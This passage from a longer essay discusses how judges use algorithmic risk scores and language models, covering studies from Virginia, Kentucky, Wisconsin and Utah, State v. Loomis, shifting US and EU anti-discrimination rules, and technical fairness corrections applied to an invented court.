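Newsom himself listed drawbacks of using models, including that they invent things and that litigants might manipulate them. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, add that an ordinary chat window shows one answer and hides how much the answers vary. They suspect that judges will consult models mostly in hard cases, where a single answer can anchor a judge's thinking. The word "landscaping" has unclear limits, much like "vehicle" in Hart's example of a rule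 banning vehicles from a park, and a chatbot can make a choice about those limits look like a fact about English. But Newsom published his questions and the models' replies, so his critics could check them.

The judges in a Shenzhen court whom John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li studied in 2024 decided the result first and then asked a model to write the reasons. Because those reasons always supported the judge's decision, mistakes in them were easy to miss. Kennedy's judge in the bus strike had to work through the legal materials to find out whether they would support the result that seemed fair. A model that writes reasons on request makes it much easier to skip that test.

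### How often judges follow a score

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent drug, theft and fraud felonies. Legislators wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission set a cut-off and recommended an alternative punishment for anyone below it. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

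The score influenced judges but did not determine their decisions. Fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative punishment received one. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Judges departed from the score most noticeably for young people, who reoffend more often and so score higher. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame.

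Judges used the same freedom less evenly by race. The 2019 draft found no change in racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities grew in the courts that relied most on the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Ferrari and colleagues cite a later study of 27,357 Virginia drug sentences, which concluded that the state's tool had reduced the disparity between men and women but created one that favoured white offenders.

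The best-designed test of whether scores improve decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the published score described earlier. This made the assignment close to random. Assignment ran for thirty months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which uses the data to simulate how the results might change with a wider range of judges.

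Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges departed from the score's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when they had not seen the score and in 24.5 per cent when they had, so on balance it changed about one decision in eighteen. It did not make decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

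*Triage Score* gives the results for 9,855 cases from a larger trial by the same research group in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from a paper file without a hearing. Judges who did not see the score required cash bail from about 80 per cent of the people it would have released without payment, and judges who saw it still required cash bail from about 72 per cent. The recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, although they had been harsher in Dane County. Each jurisdiction sets its own cut-offs, so the same PSA score can lead to different recommendations.

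| Where | Recommendation | Share that judges did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, non-violent felonies | No jail or prison, or a shorter term | More than half |
| Kentucky bail | Release without money bail | About two thirds, for the median judge |
| Dane County bail, score shown | Release or cash bail | 24.5% |
| Utah bail, score shown | Release without cash bail | 72% |
| Bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study | Release | 12% |
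| The same judges | Detention | 54% |

The Kentucky figure comes from Stevenson and Doleac (2018), and the last two rows come from *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, NBER's summary of work by Angelova and colleagues. The rates are not strictly comparable, because a state with a very lenient cut-off will have more overrides, but they do not suggest that American judges accept numbers without question. *Man and machine* describes a similar result from a laboratory study, in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after receiving algorithmic advice.

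Overriding a score takes little effort in the United States. In Kentucky, a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer over the telephone. Under FaXin, disagreement goes on the judge's record, so American override rates are a poor guide to how Chinese judges behave.

### Who takes the blame

A recommendation can affect a judge without providing any new information. Kentucky judges already had access to ratings of defendants as low, moderate or high risk when a new law in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate groups. The scoring method stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group.

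Release without money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the low and moderate groups. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored before, and this may explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the cut-off.

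Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame for a bad outcome once the legislature had recommended release, because the legislature shared it. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

The same explanation fits a strange result from Virginia. The state's score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, yet sentences for rape fell after judges began to receive it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because those who had feared headlines about a lenient sentence could now point to the score.

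Scores can also protect harsh decisions. According to The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about risk scores and found that they often used the scores selectively to justify what they already wanted to do. This is close to the CLS account of how judges use precedent. A score can make a decision easier to defend even if it did not persuade the judge.

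Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. A study reported by The Intercept (2020) found that judges there overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail about equally often. Afterwards, white defendants received it about ten percentage points more often. Most of the gap arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated the two groups differently.

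### Whether the public sees software as fair

Most experiments have found that ordinary people trust judges more than software, which probably limits how much software adds to law's neutral appearance. In "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, participants rated hypothetical proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. In the same year, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,822 people, who accepted that an algorithm would be faster and cheaper but trusted a human judge more, especially in emotionally complicated cases.

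Other results are more favourable to software. In a Dutch survey of 958 people published in 2020, Theo Araujo and colleagues found that respondents often rated high-stakes automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh reported in 2025 that Black participants gave judges who used AI higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural fairness than white and Hispanic participants did. Ferrari and colleagues take this as a sign that communities with reason to distrust judges may see AI as a check on their bias. Participants still wanted the judge to make the final decision.

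A CLS writer would be uneasy about that finding, since the people most likely to suffer from bias in the law itself may be reassured when the law is applied automatically. But those people may also be reasoning soundly, because a defendant who fears a prejudiced judge is worried about bias in how the law is applied.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found that the gap between human and AI judges narrowed, and sometimes disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. Tom Tyler's interviews in Chicago had shown that people care about fair procedure when they judge a court, and they seem to judge machines the same way. A court could add a hearing and an explanation without changing the rule it applies, so a better procedure could lead people to accept the Kansas damages cap as readily as a fair rule.

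These experiments asked people about imaginary cases, and most took place before language models could write a competent judgment. The preference for human judges also seemed to rest largely on a belief that humans are more accurate and thorough. That belief may weaken as the models improve.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis brought the best-known legal challenge to a risk score. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

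Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them, but neither he nor the judge could see how the program weighted those answers or turned them into a score, because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information used against him, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program wrongly took account of his sex.

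The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs to his risk score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the Supreme Court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to have independent reasons for the sentence.

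Reports containing a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person, and that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Judges are also warned that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that the corrections department had adopted it for purposes other than sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

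The warnings are accurate but hard to use. A judge who learns that the score may overstate minority defendants' risk cannot tell whether to read an 8 as a 7 or a 4. Checking the inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a defendant who confirms every answer still has no way to argue that the program gives one of them too much weight.

If Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, as the court found, then the score did him no harm, but its only remaining role was to make a decision the judge had already reached look better supported. CLS objected to this use of legal reasons.

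### Published formulas and secret ones

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". COMPAS is an example. Christoph Engel, Lorenz Linhardt and Marcel Schubert reanalysed ProPublica's Florida data in "Code Is Law" (2025) and found that the tool's predictions favoured jail over release. They could remove most of this tilt and make the tool more accurate and less biased against Black and young defendants, but slightly more people who would commit a crime before trial would be released. They argued that legislators and courts should decide openly how to balance those risks, rather than leave the decision to a company's code.

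Kentucky's formula shows what publication can achieve. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) prints the whole table of points. A pending case added 7 points. A history of drug or alcohol abuse, a past misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a settled local address added 2 each, and the lack of a verified means of support added 1. Scores up to 13 counted as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

Suppose two defendants both have a pending case, a drug history, a past misdemeanour and no settled address, and so score 13 points each. If one of them also cannot show a means of support, that person scores 14. After June 2011, legislation recommended release for the better-off defendant but not for the poorer one. A judge who held poverty against a defendant without saying so might have reached the same result, but nobody could have identified where poverty affected the decision.

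The published cut-off also revealed what judges had been doing. Albright calculated that, to match its judges' existing practice, Kentucky would have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. Before 2011 no judge had to state such a standard, and legislators had nothing definite to disagree with. Similarly, researchers could measure Virginia judges' leniency towards the young only by comparing the judges' sentences with the score's recommendations.

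But publication mostly helped researchers and legislators. Kentucky's judges heard "low", "moderate" or "high" over the telephone, not the underlying points, so a one-point difference could change the category they heard. Correcting problems found in a published formula may also achieve little. Virginia later removed employment and marital status from its score, and Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that this changed incarceration rates or racial disparities.

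The evidence therefore suggests that automated output exposes contested choices in some places and hides them in others. In Kentucky and Virginia, where a legislature or public body publishes the formula and cut-off and researchers can get the court records, a score has exposed choices that judges had left unstated. COMPAS and FaXin do more to hide choices, because the people they affect cannot examine how they produce their output, and FaXin also discourages judges from disagreeing. Even a published score can help a judge avoid responsibility for a decision, as the response to Kentucky's recommendations suggests.

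Language models don't fit either pattern neatly. A defendant cannot look up how many points a model gives to poverty, even if the developer publishes all its weights. But anyone who has the prompt and the model can ask again with one fact changed, as researchers did with the Czech parents. Readers can do this with Newsom's published exchanges as long as the models remain available, but not when a judge keeps the prompt private and publishes only the reasons the model wrote.

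## What laws and technical corrections treat as neutral

Anyone removing bias from a program needs an idea of what the unbiased result would be. In the invented court described earlier, a developer who corrected the rate for B's minor offenders to 10 per cent was treating the judges' handling of group A as the right one. Legislators make a similar choice when they define discrimination, and since 2025 the US federal government, some US states and the European Union have chosen quite differently.

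### Two American definitions of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact lawsuits in *Griggs*, and in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

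Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, with race deleted, and the program shortlists 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. A rejected applicant who alleges disparate treatment has to show that the company used race, which is hard when race was not in the data. An applicant who alleges disparate impact can use the gap in selection rates as initial evidence. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of impact, and here the Black applicants' rate is two thirds of the white applicants' rate. The company must then prove that the program measures something the job requires. The applicant can still win by showing that the company refused to use an equally good method with a smaller gap. Disparate impact law therefore treats a hiring test as neutral if the job requires it,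 and employers mostly decide what the job requires.

Title VII does not cover sentencing. Title VI of the same Act comes closer, because it bans racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including many police forces and state court systems. For decades a Justice Department regulation also barred these bodies from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private people could not sue under that regulation, which left enforcement to the department.

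### Washington turns against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump rejected disparate impact altogether in an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025). The order rests on "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", a principle under which the law treats people as individuals and not as members of a race. Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits, court settlements and state laws that relied on disparate impact. On this view, a process is neutral if nobody in it uses race or sex, and nobody has to justify the results.

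One of the order's smaller instructions fits awkwardly with that view. It tells officials to advise employers on opening up jobs "regardless of whether an applicant has a college education". The drafters evidently accepted that a requirement can apply equally to everyone and still shut people out for no good reason, which was the complaint about the diploma rule in *Griggs*, though they objected to counting the excluded people by race.

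The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI effects rule in December 2025. It argued that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court had held, and that an agency may not forbid what Congress permits. It also argued that a police force or court that fears liability for unequal results will start adjusting those results by race, which the Constitution forbids. The first argument is strong, although the justices had assumed, without deciding, that the effects rules were valid. Officials had also issued the first of these rules in December 1964, five months after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, which weakens a claim about the statute's original meaning.

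Other agencies followed. The consumer finance bureau dropped disparate impact from its lending rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, and Husch Blackwell reported that most opposed the change. The Department of Transportation (2026) changed its Title VI rules in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July.

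The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which tells the rest of the government what the law means, went further in June and concluded that the federal employment commission's guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. In the passage that Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes, the Office accepts unequal impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". This is Freeman's perpetrator's perspective, and it fits software poorly because a program that learned to use postcodes from old records has no intentions, and the company that bought it may have had none either.

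The opinion does not change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue. So in December 2026 a worker can still sue over a biased hiring program but should not expect federal help. That may change because, as Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reported in October, the Supreme Court has agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute.

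The government's worry about racial adjustment has some basis. In 2004 New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had scored well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

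But the April order overstates the problem when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination arising from any difference in results. Potomac Law explains that an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies the practice, and the law professor Michael Selmi found in 2006 that plaintiffs seldom won these cases outside disputes over written tests. The administration also still looks at group results. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Attorney General advised recipients of federal money in July 2025 to check the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria, out of concern that institutions were using them to favour minority applicants covertly.

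A second order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers. The order responded to real distortions. In 2024, for example, Google's image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as people of several races.

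The order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and lists critical race theory, intersectionality and systemic racism among its concepts. In federal purchasing, ideas that Freeman, Crenshaw and Bell developed to describe bias in the law can therefore count as bias in a model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks what being free of DEI would mean in practice. An official might ask a model why Black applicants failed Test 21 four times as often as white applicants. An answer that mentions Washington's segregated schools reports a fact about the city, but whether readers find it ideological depends on which explanation they already consider normal.

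### What the states have done

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal impact, and it exempted programs designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) argued that the state was making companies prevent unintended impact while permitting deliberate discrimination in the name of diversity. Twenty days later the governor signed a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

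From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require companies to tell people when a program materially influences a decision about their job, home, loan, schooling, insurance, health care or public benefits. Someone who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and does not "default to the system output". The company has to offer that review only where it is commercially reasonable. Companies will no longer have a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a change that EPIC, a privacy group, complains about. Ordinary discrimination law will still apply, and a company cannot use the program as an excuse.

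The new law therefore treats a decision as fair if it is based on accurate facts and an attentive person has checked it. People can correct the facts but have no right to correct a prediction or a score, and companies may keep their formulas secret. Eric Loomis had much the same rights against COMPAS in Wisconsin. The new law would not have helped him in any case, because it does not cover courts.

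Illinois still regulates results for groups. Since January 2026, its employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use postcodes as a proxy for one. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets criminal defendants challenge a sentence with statistics from their county, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, which Warren McCleskey could not do.

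Even California's Act needs a baseline. A defendant shows that a sentence was too harsh by comparing it with the sentences of people convicted of the same offence, and that comparison would not show a problem with a law that punished crack more severely than powder. Another part of the Act, about charging, compares people who engaged in similar conduct. A judge would have to decide whether possessing crack and possessing powder are similar, which is what Congress and its critics disagreed about.

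### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that judges use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case. A program that drafts a judgment would normally fall within this class, while one that only removes names from published judgments would not. The Act also bans police and others from using solely profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime, a ban that has applied since February 2025.

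Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, so they can keep the variable that would reveal a 12.8-point gap. They must also guard against feedback loops. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court software and the other listed uses. Makers of AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, have until 2 August 2028.

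A sentencing recommender trained on every sentence a country's courts had passed would do well on completeness and representativeness, but it would still recommend the usual sentences. The reference to prohibited discrimination adds a further requirement. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The directives that define it cover fields such as employment, education, and goods and services, but not sentencing. A court could instead apply the general ban on discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Still, if a national criminal code punished a drug associated with one group more harshly, a developer could not fix that by cleaning the data.

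Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that European AI rules use the language of fundamental rights but in fact manage risk and social stability. The AI Act's data duties support this argument, since they require developers to reduce bias but give defendants no right to an unbiased recommendation. However, the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, so the language of rights has some legal force.

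### Engineering corrections and an unequal rule

In the invented court, judges who were harsher on minor offenders from group B imprisoned 310 people from group A and 450 from group B. The totals were the same when the judges were fair but the legislature classed B's form of cocaine as a serious offence. Anyone who looked only at the totals could not tell whether the bias was in how judges applied the law or in the law itself, so the example is a good test of what engineers' corrections do.

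As one correction, the developer could relabel the records by asking careful reviewers to decide the old cases again under the statute, without knowing anyone's group. If the reviewers treat B's minor offenders as the judges treated A's, the totals become 310 and 310. Under the unequal statute, the same reviewers would correctly class crack possession as serious, and the totals would stay at 310 and 450.

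In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a more mechanical kind of relabelling. It swaps the labels of the most borderline cases until both groups have the same rate, leaving the overall total unchanged. In either version of the court, 380 people from each group would be labelled "prison". These would include 70 people from A whom the judges had spared, so equality comes partly from being harsher to A.

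Under the unequal statute, this method also helps the wrong people. It first relabels B's 50 minor offenders, who are its most borderline prisoners, and then 20 of the 400 serious offenders. Of those 400, 160 are in prison for crack because of the statute. If the records show only that an offence was serious, about 8 of the 160 would be relabelled. The group totals match, but nearly all of the 160 keep the same label.

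| Correction | Judges are harsher on B's minor offenders (A and B in prison) | Statute is harsher on B's drug (A and B in prison) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 and 450 | 310 and 450 |
| Reviewers decide the old cases again under the statute | 310 and 310 | 310 and 450 |
| Developer swaps labels until the rates match | 380 and 380 | 380 and 380 |
| Legislature treats crack like powder | 310 and 450 | 310 and 310 |

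Another correction keeps the predictions unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to choose these cut-offs so that error rates match across groups, which would answer ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. But a developer who measures errors against past sentences treats the crack sentences as correct.

The developer could instead aim for equal totals, starting with a program that recommends prison for every serious offender, 300 from A and 500 from B. Because all 500 have the same score, the program would have to let off 200 of them by lot to bring B down to 300. On average, this would spare 80 of the 200 crack offenders and 120 people whose crimes would have sent a member of A to prison. The other 120 crack offenders would still go to prison. American employers may not do anything similar with their tests, because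 Congress banned different cut-offs by race or sex in 1991. It did so partly because a federal agency had been ranking job seekers' test scores within their own racial group.

Counterfactual tests, such as swapping the parents in the Czech custody study, check whether a program's output changes when a person's name or sex is changed. They work well on language models, which take names as input, and they detect the most obvious bias in application. They miss proxies, such as the district in the invented court. The crack rule would also pass them, because it depends on the drug and not on the person.

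Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a deeper version in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. A prediction passes this test if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group and had everything that follows from membership changed too. A crack user from B might then have been a powder user, so the test would flag the statute. But someone has to decide what follows from membership. The law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2019 that race is not a detachable feature like a name. If a researcher holds constant someone's neighbourhood, school and police record, the comparison leaves out much of what race means in American life.

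In "Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell sort such measures by whether a program that copied every past decision perfectly would pass. A perfect copy makes no errors, so it would pass any test that compares error rates, which they call bias-preserving. It would fail a test that requires equal totals, which they call bias-transforming, because it would repeat the 310 and 450. They argue that EU discrimination law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new wrongs, so anyone who uses a bias-preserving test in Europe should have to justify starting from past decisions.

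The distinction catches a mistake that ordinary accuracy tests encourage, but a bias-transforming measure can miss inequality in the rule itself. Wachter and her colleagues favour a measure that compares groups within categories the law accepts as relevant, such as people with the same qualifications. The unequal statute passes if the category is "serious offence" and fails if it is "possessed this much cocaine". Even when the results are equal, the measure does not show whether 310, 380 or 450 people from each group ought to be in prison.

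### Individuals, history and the case for not using the tool

The case for ignoring group results is easiest to see in that lottery. Two people commit the same serious crime, one in each group, and only the one from B has a chance of going free. The one from A could fairly ask what other defendants' drug cases had to do with their sentence. Sentencing is about what one person did, and a court that adjusts a sentence to improve a statistic uses that person for someone else's purpose. This is a strong argument against adjusting results at the end of the process, but a weaker one against changing the rule at the start, because "treat like people alike" requires deciding which facts make two people alike. In the example, the legislature made that decision when it treated crack and powder as different.

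Some scholars would instead build a correction for past injustice into the software. In "Algorithmic Reparation" (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argued that most work on fair machine learning assumes merit would decide everything in society if errors were removed. They want designers to start from the harm done to particular groups and use algorithms to undo it. In 2020, Alex Hanna and colleagues drew on critical race theory to criticise engineers for treating race as a fixed personal attribute like height, when institutions produce it and its meaning varies from place to place.

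It is easier to see how this would work for university places or loans than for prison. In 2019 Aziz Huq made the most practical proposal for criminal courts, which was to ask whether a tool leaves a racial minority better or worse off on balance, counting the crimes it prevents in their neighbourhoods as well as the damage that detention does to defendants and their families. This test rightly counts Black victims, whose deaths mattered less in Georgia's courts. But people from the same neighbourhood may disagree about how to weigh a burglary against a month in jail, and the test includes no way to decide who should speak for them.

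Reparation also needs a way to identify who should benefit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that general societal discrimination does not justify racial preferences in university admissions, so an explicit racial adjustment to a sentence would almost certainly be struck down. An adjustment by district would be easier to defend. In the invented court, a reduction for minor offenders from Northside would benefit 630 people from B and 70 from A who had suffered no discrimination before the program was introduced. It would exclude the 70 from B who live elsewhere.

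Others think courts should not use the tools at all. More than a hundred civil rights and community groups signed a statement against pretrial risk scores in 2018. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the scores for years, withdrew its support in 2020. Rejecting the tools makes most sense where, as with violent rearrest, the prediction is usually wrong and a mistake deprives someone of liberty. But it leaves the previous system in place. In November 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, so the state kept cash bail. Some civil rights groups and the bail industry had opposed the law.

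Rules against machine analysis can protect judges too. Since 2019, it has been a crime in France to use judges' names in published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict their behavior. The ban prevents litigants from seeking out a friendly judge, but it also prevents the kind of study that found gender slant among American appeals judges. In a 2019 article, Sandra Mayson instead suggested changing what courts do with a high risk score. Mayson argued that any prediction based on an unequal past will reproduce the inequality, and that the harm depends on whether a high score leads to jail or to help with transport, housing or treatment.

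A more modest proposal is to publish the choice of baseline and let people contest it. Idaho has come close for bail with a 2019 law that opens the data behind a pretrial risk tool to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops companies from claiming trade secrecy to avoid these disclosures. Loomis had asked for roughly the same access. A fuller version would require a court to publish what the label is, whose past decisions or arrests supplied it, where the cut-off lies, and how the totals would change under another choice. Few defendants could use such a document, but public defenders and legislators could. Publication would not help people who lose the argument over the baseline, as those serving crack sentences did between 1995 and 2010.

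### The demand for a standard

Opponents of CLS often complained that the critics attacked every standard and offered none, and the same complaint applies to people who find bias in every corrected program. If all baselines are political, so is the critics' own. Kennedy would have agreed and said that people should argue about the choice openly. That answer is enough for a scholar, who can show that a judge made a choice without knowing which choice was right. But it doesn't help an engineer who has to set a cut-off by a deadline and will probably keep the old one if the critic doesn't suggest another.

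Unger proposed something more definite, "destabilization rights", which would let people break open institutions that have become closed to ordinary challenge and that keep some groups beneath others. Applied to software, this gives a standard for judging who controls a tool and how easily they can be made to change it. FaXin, whose recommendations count against judges who disagree, does badly by that standard, and a bail score under Idaho's law does better. The standard is little help in judging the score itself, because a court could adopt a very harsh cut-off openly and keep it easy to reverse.

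Critics have also won arguments without a complete theory of equality, by asking a rule's defenders to justify the difference it makes. The Sentencing Commission found that nothing about the effects of crack and powder, two forms of the same drug, justified punishing crack a hundred times as heavily by weight. That finding was enough to condemn the old ratio, but it did not establish what the new ratio should be. Senator Dick Durbin had proposed treating the two forms equally, Senator Jeff Sessions would not go below about 20 to 1, and Congress passed their compromise of 18 to 1.
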